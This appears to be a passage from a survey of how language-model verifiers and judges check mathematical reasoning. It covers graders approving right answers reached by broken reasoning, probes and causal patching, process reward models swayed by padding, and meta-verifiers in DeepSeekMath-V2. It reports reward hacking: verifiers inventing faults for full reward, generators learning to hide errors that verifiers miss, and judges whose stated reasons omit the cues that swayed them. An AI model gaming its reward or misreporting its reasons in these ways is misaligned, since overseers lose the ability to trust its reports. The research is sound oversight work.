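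Many tests of checkers, including *Variation in Verification*, which covers 15 models, count a response as correct if its final answer matches the key. In that study, checkers recognized correct responses more often on easy problems, and their success generally rose with their own ability to solve problems, most steadily at medium difficulty. Checkers that solved the problem again instead of checking the steps would produce this pattern, but so might checkers that examined the steps carefully, because checking a derivation takes some of the same skill as writing one.

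*Hard2Verify* compares checking with solving at the level of steps. Models judged their own solutions, and they consistently judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. A model that approved every step would be right on exactly the share of steps it had written correctly, so the result shows only that the models did better than approving everything, not that checking is easier than solving.

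Language model judges can overlook bad reasoning when the result is right, a bias researchers call "fallacy oversight". *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) gives the example of an argument that 3.8 is greater than 3.11 because it has fewer digits. A judge that checks only the conclusion will accept this argument because the conclusion is correct.

### Grading right answers with broken reasoning

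The Valid-Answer-Invalid-Reasoning (VAIR) dataset consists entirely of such cases. Sun and colleagues started with correct solutions to grade-school and competition mathematics problems and introduced four kinds of flaw, leaving the right answer in place:

- Missing premise (258 items): they removed a fact from the question, so that the solution relies on information the question no longer gives.
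- Missing reasoning (228 items): they removed an essential step from the solution.
- Shuffled reasoning (259 items): they put the steps in random order, so that some use results the solution has not yet derived.
- Circular reasoning (256 items): a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, rewrote the solution in grand academic language that asserts the answer without deriving it.

The researchers checked all 1,001 items by hand. They also built two control sets of 861 solutions each, one with valid reasoning and right answers and the other with invalid reasoning and wrong answers. An agent that only compares answers would do well on both controls but fail almost every VAIR item.

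Each grader scored a solution from 0 to 3 points, with 3 reserved for flawless work. The instructions were to grade strictly on the reasoning, and they included six graded examples. One example solution had its steps out of order and got 1 point, and another used numbers the student had invented and got 0. The researchers counted a grade as correct if a valid solution got 3 or a flawed one got less.

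They tested nine models: o1, GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Fable 5 from Anthropic, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and DeepSeek R1. Every model solved at least 94.7% of the original problems and correctly graded at least 90.5% of the valid controls and 97.4% of the invalid controls. On the VAIR items, o1 graded 25.2% correctly and GPT-5 51.6%. Claude Fable 5 did best, with 83.4%.

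The comparison between VAIR items and invalid controls had a possible flaw, because Gemini 3 Flash had written all the invalid controls and graders might have recognized its style. Sun and colleagues therefore made 240 new invalid controls that imitated the style of the original solutions. The five models they retested still caught between 88.75% and 99.58% of the errors.

A checker that only compared final answers would have passed about 95% or more of the VAIR items. No model behaved this way, and even o1 passed only 75%. The models caught most of the circular solutions, but many struggled with shuffled steps, and all did poorly when a step was missing.

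A grader that gave full marks to solutions with a missing line or shuffled steps was not following its instructions, which counted logical leaps as significant errors and included an example of a shuffled solution losing two points. This is true even if one thinks the standard is too strict because a solution with a missing line is merely terse, or because a reader can put shuffled steps back in order.

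Checkers also overlook missing steps that nobody removed on purpose. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) describes an audit of a model that checks whether the reasoning in a solution justifies its answer. A manual review of 17 sampled cases in which this checker disagreed with GPT-5.4 found that GPT-5.4 was right in 13. In 10 of those 13, the checker had accepted a solution that left out an important step.

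### People on the same task

Sun and colleagues also recruited 195 people in the United States, who each solved 3 problems and graded 9 solutions. They received $10, plus 10 cents for each correct item. They solved 80.8% of the problems and correctly graded 83.1% of the valid controls, 80.3% of the invalid controls and 74.5% of the VAIR items. They too were close to chance on solutions with a missing step.

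The difference between solving and VAIR grading was therefore 6.3 points for people and at least 11 for Claude Fable 5. Part of the reason is that people were much worse at solving the problems to begin with. They also worked only on grade-school problems, while the models had harder ones as well. In absolute terms, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than the human participants.

Someone who relies on a grader mainly needs to know how much a full mark should raise their confidence in the reasoning when the answer is right. As in the 50-step example, a full mark multiplies the odds that the reasoning is valid by a ratio, here the share of valid solutions that get full marks divided by the share of VAIR items that do. The nine models gave full marks to between 90.5% and 96.6% of the valid solutions, which gives the ranges below.

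| Grader | VAIR items given full marks | Full marks multiply the odds of valid reasoning by |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 74.8% | 1.2 to 1.3 |
| GPT-5 | 48.4% | 1.9 to 2.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 46.3% | 2.0 to 2.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.1% | 4.3 to 4.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 16.6% | 5.5 to 5.8 |
| People, on easier problems | 25.5% | 3.3 |

If 90% of the solutions with right answers have valid reasoning, that share rises to about 92% among solutions that o1 gives full marks and about 98% among those that Claude Fable 5 does. These figures apply to the mixture of flaws in VAIR. A first agent's flaws would be easier to catch if they were mostly circular arguments and harder if they were mostly skipped steps.

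### What the graders wrote while grading

Sun and colleagues suspected that a correct answer biases the grader toward approval, which they called "answer confirmation bias". They first looked for it in the graders' written reasoning. Another model, Claude Haiku 5.5, classified each text as independent solving, in which the grader works out the answer itself and compares it with the solution's, or step tracing, in which it follows the solution line by line. Haiku also recorded whether the grader missed the flaw, noticed something odd but excused it, or rejected the solution.

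A substantial share of the texts on VAIR items showed the grader solving the problem independently. GPT-5.4, for example, graded a shuffled solution about the hours someone spent watching a television series. It recomputed each day's hours, said the order was not ideal, and gave full marks. Such excuses largely disappeared when the answer was wrong.

Other graders followed the flawed steps and still approved them. In one problem, a 60-mile bike trip includes a stop after 20 miles and another 15 miles before the end. The flawed solution calculates that 40 miles remain after the first stop, then gives the distance between stops as 25 miles without subtracting the last 15. DeepSeek R1 noted the missing subtraction, reasoned that the student must have done it internally, and gave full marks. The circular solution to the problem about toy cars and trucks justifies its answer with an invented "Principle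 of Quantifiable Equilibrium". GPT-6 Astra credited the student with an equation that this solution never states.

A second agent can therefore read every step and still repair the chain using its own ability to solve the problem. This also happens in harder mathematics. In a case from *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), a model graded the same proof 16 times and gave it the maximum of 7 points every time, although the human grade was 5. In one review, the model noticed an indexing error but dismissed it as a minor typo.

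Haiku's classifications give only a rough idea of how common each behavior is. When the researchers labelled 100 texts, their labels matched Haiku's on 73% of the texts for workflow and 75% for how the grader handled the flaw. The researchers labelled 62 of the 100 texts as step tracing, so a classifier that always chose "step tracing" would have matched 62% of their workflow labels. Of the 47 texts that Haiku labelled as independent solving, the researchers gave 29 the same label.

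The instructions to Haiku also defined independent solving as solving the problem and then glossing over the student's steps, so the label combines how a grader worked with whether it checked the steps poorly. For closed models, Haiku saw only a summary of the reasoning. Even the full text may not reflect how the grader reached its verdict, a problem that may also affect the first agent's chain of thought.

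### Probing the graders' internal activity

The researchers could look inside four open models, GPT-oss-20B and three sizes of Qwen3. These models showed the same weakness on VAIR items, even when a short prompt told them to reject any solution with gaps or invalid steps, including one whose final number was right.

Sun and colleagues recorded the model's internal activity at the end of each solution, just before grading began. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict from this activity whether the reasoning was valid. They trained it on valid solutions that the model had accepted and flawed ones that it had rejected. For GPT-oss-20B, the probe was about 89% accurate on new examples of these two kinds, but less than 50% accurate on flawed solutions that the model had accepted.

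Sun and colleagues conclude that a right answer can corrupt the model's internal representation of bad reasoning. But the probe may simply have learned to predict the model's verdict, because the model had accepted every valid solution in the probe's training examples and rejected every flawed one. It would then fail on flawed solutions that the model accepted. To address this, they trained another probe on examples that also included wrongly accepted solutions. For GPT-oss-20B, the new probe still did little better than chance on such solutions.

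Their results for individual kinds of flaw are hard to reconcile with this. GPT-oss-20B rejected only 22.8% of the shuffled solutions, but a probe trained on all the groups identified 84.0% of them as invalid, so the model must have accepted most of the solutions that the probe caught. On missing premises, the probe and the model were about equally accurate, at 66.4% and 68.2%.

The model's activity thus seems to contain information about shuffled steps that does not affect its verdict, though a probe can detect the shuffling even if the model does not treat it as a fault. When a premise is missing, the model seems more likely to have simply not noticed. Comparing answers is also a poor explanation in that case, because a grader given a question with a missing fact cannot work out the answer unless it remembers the problem or takes the fact from the solution.

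The researchers then applied probes at ten points in the models' reasoning. For wrongly accepted solutions, the estimated probability that the reasoning was valid started near 0.5 and rose above 0.8 just before the verdict. The model's own reasoning seems to have led it to accept them, but this probe too may only have been detecting the approaching verdict.

### Changing the answer inside the model

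Probes show correlations. To test whether the right answer causes the acceptance, Sun and colleagues intervened directly:

1. Take a flawed solution with a right answer that the model accepted.
2. Add one to the final answer, which makes it wrong, and record the model's internal activity at the answer.
3. Run the model on the original solution again, but replace its activity at the answer with the recorded activity.
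4. See whether the verdict changes from correct to incorrect.

This is called causal patching. They replaced the activity either in every layer of the model or only in the layer where the probe had been most accurate. For comparison, they also changed the answer in the text.

| Model | Verdict flips, answer changed in text | Verdict flips, all layers patched | Verdict flips, one layer patched |
|---|---|---|---|
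| GPT-oss-20B | 69.8% | 55.6% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 80.5% | 80.5% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.5% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.3% | 85.6% | 44.1% |

The answer clearly helps determine the verdict. The evidence for this is stronger than the graders' own texts because it does not depend on how the models described their grading. The flip rates did not differ significantly between kinds of flaw.

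But a flip does not mean that the model started to check the reasoning. In one example, GPT-oss-20B had praised a circular simplification of an algebraic expression. After the patch, it rejected the solution because one coefficient was wrong, but still did not object to the circular argument. Any good checker would reject a wrong final answer, so a flip shows only that the model had accepted the solution at least partly because of its answer.

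Qwen3-4B still accepted about half of these solutions after the answer in the text had become wrong. In those cases it was neither checking the steps properly nor comparing the answer with a correct one it had worked out itself.

### Models trained to score steps

Sun and colleagues suspect that the bias comes from training that rewards right answers, but they did not test this. They note that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 did better than the other models, so some developers may already have found ways to improve step checking.

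If rewarding answers is the cause, models trained to judge steps should do better. The researchers tested three process reward models and a general decision model called Jev on the same material. The process reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B rejected 93.8% of the invalid controls and accepted 79.3% of the valid ones, but it caught only 67.8% of the VAIR items, the best result of the four. Its approval multiplies the odds of valid reasoning by about 2.5, calculated as in the table of graders. The four models caught between 74% and 91% of circular solutions but only 18% to 49% of those with a missing step.

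One possible reason is that these models give too little weight to what came before a step. If a solution jumps from "40 miles remain" to "so the stops are 25 miles apart", a model that looks mainly at the second line may accept it because it is true, even though the steps in between are missing.

The training labels may be another cause, though this explanation and the previous one are both conjectures. To save human labor, developers often have a language model continue a solution many times from a given step and score the step by how many continuations reach the right answer. A strong solver can often recover from a bad step, which gives that step a good score. For example, if it starts from the claim that half the club's members are seniors, it may notice the error and still reach 30. The step checker then learns from labels that reflect the same problem-solving ability that misleads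 the larger models.

### Padding, order and confident wording

A step checker should also not change its mind when the writing changes but the reasoning does not. Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, tested this on five process reward models with 4,687 solutions. They edited the solutions in one of three ways:

- They added sentences that only restated earlier results.
- They reordered steps that did not depend on each other.
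- They added phrases such as "clearly" and "by definition".

Unlike the middle edit, the shuffling in VAIR breaks the dependence between steps. A good checker should object to the shuffling and ignore the middle edit.

Padding can raise a score by simple arithmetic if the model averages its step scores. Let a solution have k steps with an average score of r, and add m restatements with an average score of r′. The overall score then changes by:

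m/(k + m) × (r′ − r)

If a solution's score is the average of its step scores, a four-step solution that scores 0.6 rises to 0.75 when someone adds four restatements that score 0.9 each. Multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct, as Lightman and colleagues did, does not reward this padding.

The researchers measured how well the scores correlated with correctness before and after each edit, and how often an edit raised a solution's score by more than 10%.

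| Model | Correlation before editing | Fall after padding | Fall after reordering | Scores up over 10%, padding | Scores up over 10%, reordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 0.381 | 0.128 | 0.152 | 22.4% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 0.434 | 0.089 | 0.035 | 47.6% | 21.5% |
| Skywork | 0.412 | 0.048 | 0.115 | 11.8% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek-Math-PRM | 0.395 | 0.093 | 0.049 | 38.8% | 15.1% |
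| RLHFlow | 0.100 | −0.059 | −0.014 | 1.9% | 1.4% |

RLHFlow looks stable only because its scores were already weakly related to correctness. Confident wording had a much smaller effect on all five models. It lowered the correlation by at most 0.020, though it raised 13.9% of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM's scores by more than 10%.

Some of the effect of reordering may be justified, because reordering can make a solution invalid. Three annotators checked 500 edited solutions and found that 11.3% of the reordered ones were no longer valid. The researchers removed those, but the annotators had not checked most of the set, so other invalid solutions may remain. The experiment also counted a solution as correct if its final answer was right, so the correlations cannot show whether a model recognizes bad reasoning behind a right answer.

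Shihab and colleagues tried three simple defenses on Math-Shepherd. The best one used the lower of Math-Shepherd's score and a separate language model's score. It detected 34% of the reordered solutions and 19% of the padded ones, and falsely flagged about 5% of untouched solutions.

### Valid steps in an unfamiliar form

A checker that has learned what solutions usually look like can also reject good work. Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026), in *Beyond the Answer Key*, demonstrate this with simple equations such as 4x + 7 = 2x − 5. The usual solution subtracts 2x from both sides, then 7, and reaches x = −6. An equally valid solution starts by doubling both sides:

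1. 8x + 14 = 4x − 10
2. 4x = −24
3. x = −6

The researchers varied solutions in six such ways. For each solution, they asked three open models whether the final answer was right, whether all the steps were valid, and which step was the first bad one. An exact program supplied the correct labels. Some solutions, like those in VAIR, reached the right answer despite an invalid step. The table shows how often the models said that a solution with a right answer contained a bad step.

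| Model | Valid, usual form | Flawed, usual form | Valid, unfamiliar form | Flawed, unfamiliar form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 1.7% | 98.3% | 75.6% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 6.1% | 83.1% | 83.9% | 73.9% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 7.8% | 98.3% | 85.3% | 84.2% |

When solutions took the usual form, the models were good at finding errors in work that reached the right answer. Those errors were false lines of algebra, which are easier to spot than a missing step. On unfamiliar solutions, all three models rejected valid work slightly more often than flawed work, so their approval was, if anything, a sign of bad reasoning.

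Comparing answers cannot explain these rejections, because the answers were right. Phi-4-Reasoning recognized the right answer in 92.2% of the valid solutions in the usual form, but in only 56.4% of the unfamiliar ones. Substituting −6 into the equation would have shown that the answer was right, since both sides come to −17. Mazdarani and Toxtli call this template sensitivity, meaning that the checker relies on how a solution usually looks.

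Training on unfamiliar solutions helped some models and made others worse. Phi-4-Reasoning improved most when it learned from explanations written by Gemini 3 Flash, after which it accepted 93.6% of the valid unfamiliar solutions and caught 99.7% of the flawed ones with right answers. The same kind of training left Qwen3-14B catching only 10.6% of those flawed solutions. When Phi-4-Reasoning was trained on plain labelled examples instead and its verdicts were decided by a majority vote of seven samples, it accepted every solution, valid or not. Voting can remove random mistakes, but it reinforces a mistake that the model makes most of the time. Without any extra training, voting lowered GPT-OSS 20B's accuracy on the steps of unfamiliar solutions from 54.1% to 31.1%.

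Each of these results comes from a single training run. The test used the same six kinds of variation as the training, so the successful model may have learned six more templates rather than how to check algebra in general.

Checkers also penalize unexpected answers to more advanced problems. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a test of how well models grade university-level proofs, includes problems that ask for a proof of a false statement. One concerns the conditions under which a network has a unique minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all its points. Some solvers gave a counterexample showing that one of the conditions was unnecessary. A model grader agreed that the counterexample was valid, then faulted the solution for refuting the claim it was supposed to prove. When solutions claimed to prove a false statement in abstract algebra, model graders praised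 the proofs, while human graders gave them 0.

A stricter protocol can reduce both kinds of error. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, an agent built to check each step separately found the fatal flaw in all 10 invalid proofs and accepted 8 of the 11 valid ones. It did not accept the other three because they relied on unstated conventions of their field. It accepted one of these three after the researchers gave it a reference solution and the original conditions of the problem.

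## Whether the second agent's stated reasons support its verdict

The agent that calculates half of 90 as 40 rejects the flawed club chain at the right step but for a false reason, and that matters if anyone uses the reason. When a system sends the chain back for repair, the first agent receives a correction to its halving but is not told that seniors are a third of the club. A person who sees that the objection is false might overrule it and accept a bad chain.

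Wu and Raghunathan (2026) measured how much a reviewer's reasons contribute apart from its verdict in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*. One copy of a small model, Qwen3-8B, solved mathematics problems, a second copy reviewed the solutions, and the first revised them over up to 20 rounds. The researchers replaced every verdict with the true one, so only the comments could affect the results. On hard problems, the second copy's comments raised final accuracy by 5.2 points over a bare notice that the solution appeared incorrect. Comments from a specially trained reviewer added another 3.2 points.

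### How often right verdicts come with wrong reasons

The checking half of *AdvancedMathBench* gives each model two scores, one for its verdicts alone and one for its verdicts and reasons together. Experts with doctoral-level training annotated 888 proofs written by models, marking the first fatal error and any errors that a small correction would fix. Each tested model then judged the proofs and explained its verdicts. To count toward the second score, a verdict must be right and its explanation must agree with the experts' notes. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, compared the explanations with the notes, and it agreed with human assessors 96.7% of the time.

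The table shows the results on invalid proofs for five of the eleven models. The last column follows from the other two.

| Model | Rejected | Rejected for reasons that match the experts' | Right rejections with unsatisfactory reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 73.3% | 55.1% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.6% | 55.8% | 21% |
| GLM-5.2 | 66.9% | 51.5% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 49.0% | 39.1% | 20% |
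| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.9% | 35.0% | 8% |

For most models, a fifth to a quarter of the correct rejections came with unsatisfactory reasons. Claude Opus 4.8 had a smaller share, but it rejected few invalid proofs. The overall score is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on valid proofs and its accuracy on invalid ones. The best score was 76.0 out of 100 when only verdicts counted, and 65.1, by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, when reasons counted too.

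Some of these reasons may be accurate but incomplete. For example, a model might object to a notation error in a proof and miss a fatal error later on. The notation error is real, but it does not explain why the proof fails.

The two scores barely differ on valid proofs. GPT-5.5-xhigh accepted 78.9% of them under both scores. A verifier that accepts a proof reports no error, so its response contains little that could conflict with the experts' notes.

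### A reward that pays for invented faults

Training can teach a verifier to give bad reasons. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe how this happens in a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek built to write and check proofs. They collected 17,503 competition problems and had an earlier model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatal flaw. The verifier had to write a review of each proof and end with a score of its own. Its first reward was:

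R = R_format × R_score, where R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

Here, s is the expert's score and s′ is the verifier's. R_format is 1 if the response contains two set phrases and a score in the right place, and 0 otherwise. The formula does not include the content of the review.

Suppose an expert gives the flawed club chain a 0. A verifier that explains the two-to-one ratio and scores the chain 0 receives a reward of 1 × (1 − |0 − 0|) = 1. A verifier that writes "half of 90 is 40" and scores it 0 receives the same reward, so training on this reward does not favor the first review. Shao and colleagues call this a critical vulnerability, because the verifier can receive full reward on flawed proofs while reporting faults that do not exist.

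### Rewarding the review as well as the score

Their remedy adds a meta-verifier, a third model that checks whether the faults reported by the second agent exist. They built it in three steps:

1. Mathematicians rated the quality of the first verifier's reviews as 0, 0.5 or 1.
2. The researchers trained the meta-verifier to predict these ratings. It reads the problem, the proof and the review, writes its own analysis of the review, and then rates it.
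3. They trained the verifier further with a third factor in its reward: R = R_format × R_score × R_meta, where R_meta is the meta-verifier's rating.

A review gets 0 if all the faults it reports are baseless and 0.5 if only some are. It also gets 0.5 if the faults are real but the review describes the proof inaccurately or gives a score that doesn't fit the faults it found. Otherwise it gets 1. For a proof that the expert scored 0, the two rewards compare as follows, assuming that the meta-verifier applies these rules correctly:

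| What the verifier writes | First reward | Reward with the meta-verifier |
|---|---|---|
| The real fault, score 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The real fault and an invented one, score 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Only an invented fault, score 0 | 1 | 0 |
| No fault, score 1 | 0 | 0 |

After this training, the average rating of the verifier's reviews on a validation set rose from 0.85 to 0.96. Its scores were as accurate as before, so someone tracking only the scores would have missed this change.

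The meta-verifier produced both averages, and the verifier had just been trained to get high ratings from it. Part of the rise could therefore come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier tends to rate highly. New ratings by mathematicians would have shown how large that part was.

The averages also include reviews that report no faults, which can earn full marks automatically. If half the reviews earned full marks this way, the average for the other half would have risen from 0.70 to 0.92, so invented faults may have been more common at the start than a reader would infer from the initial average of 0.85.

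*CAPE* (2025) uses a simpler design, in which a meta-verifier deletes any reported fault that it cannot confirm. The paper reports that verifiers invented faults 19% of the time without this filter and 4% with it. Such a filter can only shorten the list of faults, and deleting the only real fault in a review leads to a false acceptance.

It is less certain that a meta-verifier makes reviews more useful. When Wu and Raghunathan added one to the training of their reviewer, the first agent's revised solutions hardly improved. However, they used GPT-5.2 because they did not have DeepSeek's meta-verifier, so they did not test the original directly. A different method worked better. The reviewer wrote comments without a reference solution, and training brought the probabilities it assigned to its words closer to those the same model assigned when given the reference. The training also rewarded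 correct verdicts. Final accuracy on the hard problems rose from 20.6% to 27.4%. Training the reviewer to copy comments written with the reference brought no gain.

*AdvancedMathBench* also reports a gain from rewarding reasons. A verifier rewarded only for its verdicts rejected 67.3% of invalid proofs, and one also rewarded for its reasons rejected 72.1%. The test had only 94 proofs, so the difference amounts to a handful. But the meta-verifier had access to the experts' notes, and the verifier lost reward for overlooking an error listed in them. Wu and Raghunathan's reviewer could also learn what it had missed, because it learned from a model with access to the reference solution. DeepSeek's meta-verifier has neither notes nor a reference solution and sees only what the review reports.

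### Faults that no review reports

The prompt for DeepSeek's meta-verifier explicitly requires it to treat a review's analysis of errors as reasonable if the review finds none, even if the proof contains obvious ones. The rule makes sense for a model whose job is to examine reported errors, since an acceptance reports none. It also means the meta-verifier can expose a false rejection but not a false acceptance.

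During training, the expert's score makes up for this, since accepting a proof that the expert scored 0 gets no reward (last row of the table). It does so less for smaller flaws. If the expert scored a proof 0.5, a verifier that finds no fault and gives it a 1 gets a reward of 1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, while one that gives the correct 0.5 but justifies it with an invented fault gets 0. A verifier that cannot locate the flaw therefore gets a higher reward by approving the proof than by inventing a fault. Once the system is in use, there is no expert score, and the meta-verifier's rules do not penalize mistaken approvals.

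The only way to find a missed fault is to look again. Shao and colleagues built this into a procedure that labels new proofs without human help:

1. The verifier writes n independent reviews of a proof.
2. For each review that reports faults, the meta-verifier makes m separate assessments. The review stands if a majority of them confirm its findings.
3. Among the reviews that gave the lowest score, the procedure counts how many stand. If there are at least k, the proof gets that lowest score as its label.
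4. If no review reports a fault that stands, the label is 1.
5. In all other cases the researchers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues write that its labels aligned well with expert judgments, but they give no figure. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) give one in *ScalePRM* for a simpler method, in which a model reviews a solution 16 times and a majority vote decides the label for each step. They labelled 788 steps themselves without seeing the model's labels. The majority vote matched their labels on 89% of the steps, and a single review matched them on 76%.

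Repeated reviews help only with errors that the verifier sometimes detects. If it never detects a certain kind of error, all n reviews will pass a proof that contains it, the proof will get a label of 1, and training on that label will reinforce the verifier's failure to detect such errors.

Results from *AdvancedMathBench* suggest that such blind spots are common. The best verifier tested accepted 81.4% of valid proofs and 23.0% of invalid ones. When it reviewed each proof eight times and a proof passed only if all eight reviews accepted it, 79.4% of the valid proofs and 15.0% of the invalid ones still passed. If every review had the same error rates and erred independently, only about 19% of valid proofs (0.814⁸) and almost no invalid ones would have passed. The verifier usually reached the same verdict on a proof each time, so the extra reviews caught about a third of the invalid proofs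 that a single review would have accepted.

### Training the first agent on the second agent's scores

DeepSeek also used the verifier to train the first agent, which the researchers call the proof generator. The generator writes a proof and then a review of its own proof. They added the review because the generator, when asked to judge its own work, tended to claim that it was correct even where the verifier easily found flaws. For a response in the right format, the reward is:

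R = 0.76 × R_Y + 0.24 × R_Z

R_Y is the verifier's score for the proof. R_Z measures the quality of the self-review. It is calculated by taking how close the generator's own score is to the verifier's and multiplying that by the meta-verification rating.

This formula rewards honesty when the verifier catches a fatal flaw. A generator that rates its proof correct earns 0, while one that reports the flaw and scores itself 0 earns 0.24. The incentive reverses when the verifier misses the flaw and gives the proof a 1. The generator then earns 1 if it rates the proof correct, but only 0.76 if it reports the flaw and scores itself 0. Over many rounds of training, the generator can learn to make errors that the verifier misses and to leave them unreported.

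The two agents share a training history as well as a reward. Each round of generator training started from a copy of the verifier, and later verifiers started from a model that combined both skills. A mistake about some technique could therefore pass directly from one agent to the other, and the second agent would then approve the first agent's errors because it would have made them too.

Rahman and colleagues found that models trained on a verifier's scores learned to exploit its weaknesses. In one case, a model received near-perfect rewards while getting almost no answers right. Scores can also diverge from accuracy without training. In Wu and Raghunathan's experiment, an untrained reviewer's scores rose as the first agent revised its solutions, but accuracy did not change.

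DeepSeek's final system apparently avoided the worst of this. Mathematicians graded its best proofs for 24 problems from three competitions. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. The proofs that fully solved a problem had each passed 64 reviews, and where the system failed, it typically identified real faults in its own attempts. These grades are stronger evidence than the 0.96 because people assigned them. But the graded proofs had survived an extensive search, and a user who runs one review gets much less assurance.

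### Who checks the meta-verifier

A meta-verifier is also a language model, and it may not follow its assigned protocol either. It might rate a review by its tone without going back to the proof. A fourth model could check the third, but someone would then need evidence that the fourth follows its own protocol, and the same would be true of every checker added after it.

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) studies such chains of critiques, in which each level comments on the level below. It suggests that people benefit because each critique gives the next reader a structure to work from, and because comparing two judgments is easier than making one from scratch. It recommends training AI critics to identify critical errors instead of just aggregating the judgments below them. A critic that only counts votes does not examine the proof again. It is still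 unknown how many levels are worthwhile.

The best reply to the regress is that each level can have an easier task than the one below. Shao and colleagues say that confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one, and that models need fewer examples to learn to do it. A verifier may have to examine all 50 steps of a proof to find the error, but a meta-verifier can confirm that step 31 divides by zero when x = 2 by substituting one number into that step. Eventually the remaining question may be simple enough for a person to answer, which ends the regress. The regress also ends where there is an external anchor, which is a check, such as a proof checker, whose result does not depend on a language model's judgment.

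This reply works only for rejections. The claim that 50 steps contain no error is as hard to confirm at the third level as at the second, because there is no particular step to look at. To confirm an acceptance, another checker has to review all the steps again, with whatever blind spots it shares with the earlier checkers. In DeepSeek's system it may share many, since DeepSeek trained a single model to do both jobs.

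### Influences that the review does not mention

Besides being false or incomplete, a stated reason can be true but have had little influence on the verdict. For example, the second agent may point out a real weakness in reasoning that it would have accepted if it had been attributed to a different author.

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested this by asking six models to choose the better of two texts and briefly say why. The researchers used 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. After each text they added an invented label, such as a statement that the author was educated or that the text dated from 1950. They then swapped the two labels and asked again.

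The verdict shift rate is the share of verdicts that change when the labels are swapped. The cue acknowledgment rate is the share of explanations that mention the label. A judge with a high shift rate and a low acknowledgment rate relies on labels that its explanations rarely mention.

The tables in the paper measure the shift slightly differently. They give the difference in how often the judge chose the first text under the two arrangements. If 20 of 100 verdicts follow a label and 5 move against it, 25% have changed, but the tables would show 15 points. The true shift rates may therefore be higher than these results for the stories:

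| Judge | Shift toward the newer text | Mentions the date | Shift toward the educated author | Mentions education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 points | 0% | 8 points | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 points | 1% | 19 points | 3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 31 points | 0% | 35 points | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 points | 5% | 74 points | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 points | 0% | 65 points | 1.5% |
| Llama3-70B | 14 points | 0% | 46 points | 5.5% |

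On factual answers, two of the models mentioned the labels more often in their explanations. Qwen3-235B mentioned the date in 57% of its explanations and education in 76%. But mentioning a label is not good evidence of using it. Qwen3-235B also mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of these explanations, yet that label moved its choices by only 3 points. Labels for the author's gender had almost no effect on any judge, and no explanation mentioned them.

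A few of these shifts are arguably defensible. A scientific explanation from 1950 may well be out of date, and a judge could reasonably mark it down for that. But the judge should then mention the date in its stated reasons, and it usually didn't.

Most of these models are old, and choosing between stories is very different from checking a proof. The required format also put the choice before the reason, so a judge that kept to this order could not have used the written reason to decide. Zaman and Srivastava's argument about hints also applies here, because a short explanation that omits an influence may be incomplete rather than made up.

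In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested whether judges adapt their explanations to fit a label. In most of their experiments, the judges compared two paraphrases of the same summary, both written by the same model, so there was no real difference to find. The labels attributed one text to a language model and the other to an older kind of summarizing program. Five small open models judged the pairs with swapped labels, then saw the true labels and judged again. Between 76% and 85% of the verdicts changed.

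The researchers also compared explanations from cases where the labels left the verdict unchanged. Language that fitted the label appeared in about 43% of these explanations from Mistral-7B, 25% to 35% from Llama-3.1-8B, and at most 10% from each of the other three models. Tapwal and colleagues report that the explanations changed a great deal, with an average distance of 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. That figure is hard to interpret because two unrelated texts would score about 0.5 by their formula.

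They then tried two other protocols. In one, the judge had to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before it decided. This barely helped, and 76% to 82% of verdicts still changed when the judge saw the true labels. The other protocol fixes the evidence first:

1. The judge writes notes on each criterion and quotes the passages that support them. It gives no scores and no verdict.
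2. The system locks the notes, and the judge scores each text from them alone.
3. The scores determine the verdict, and the justification may cite only the locked notes.

With this protocol, only 5% to 22% of verdicts changed. Without labels, judges using it called 82% to 94% of the equivalent pairs a tie, whereas judges using the ordinary protocol almost never did. The lower rate of change is partly a result of the design, since a judge that cannot alter its notes has less room to alter its verdict. The prompts also showed the labels while the judge was writing its notes, so the labels could still have affected which passages it quoted. The experiment covers only small models and summaries, and it reports no confidence intervals. Still, a second agent could check a reasoning chain in the same order, by quoting each step, writing down what it depends on, locking those notes and only then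 deciding.

### Reviews that contradict their verdicts

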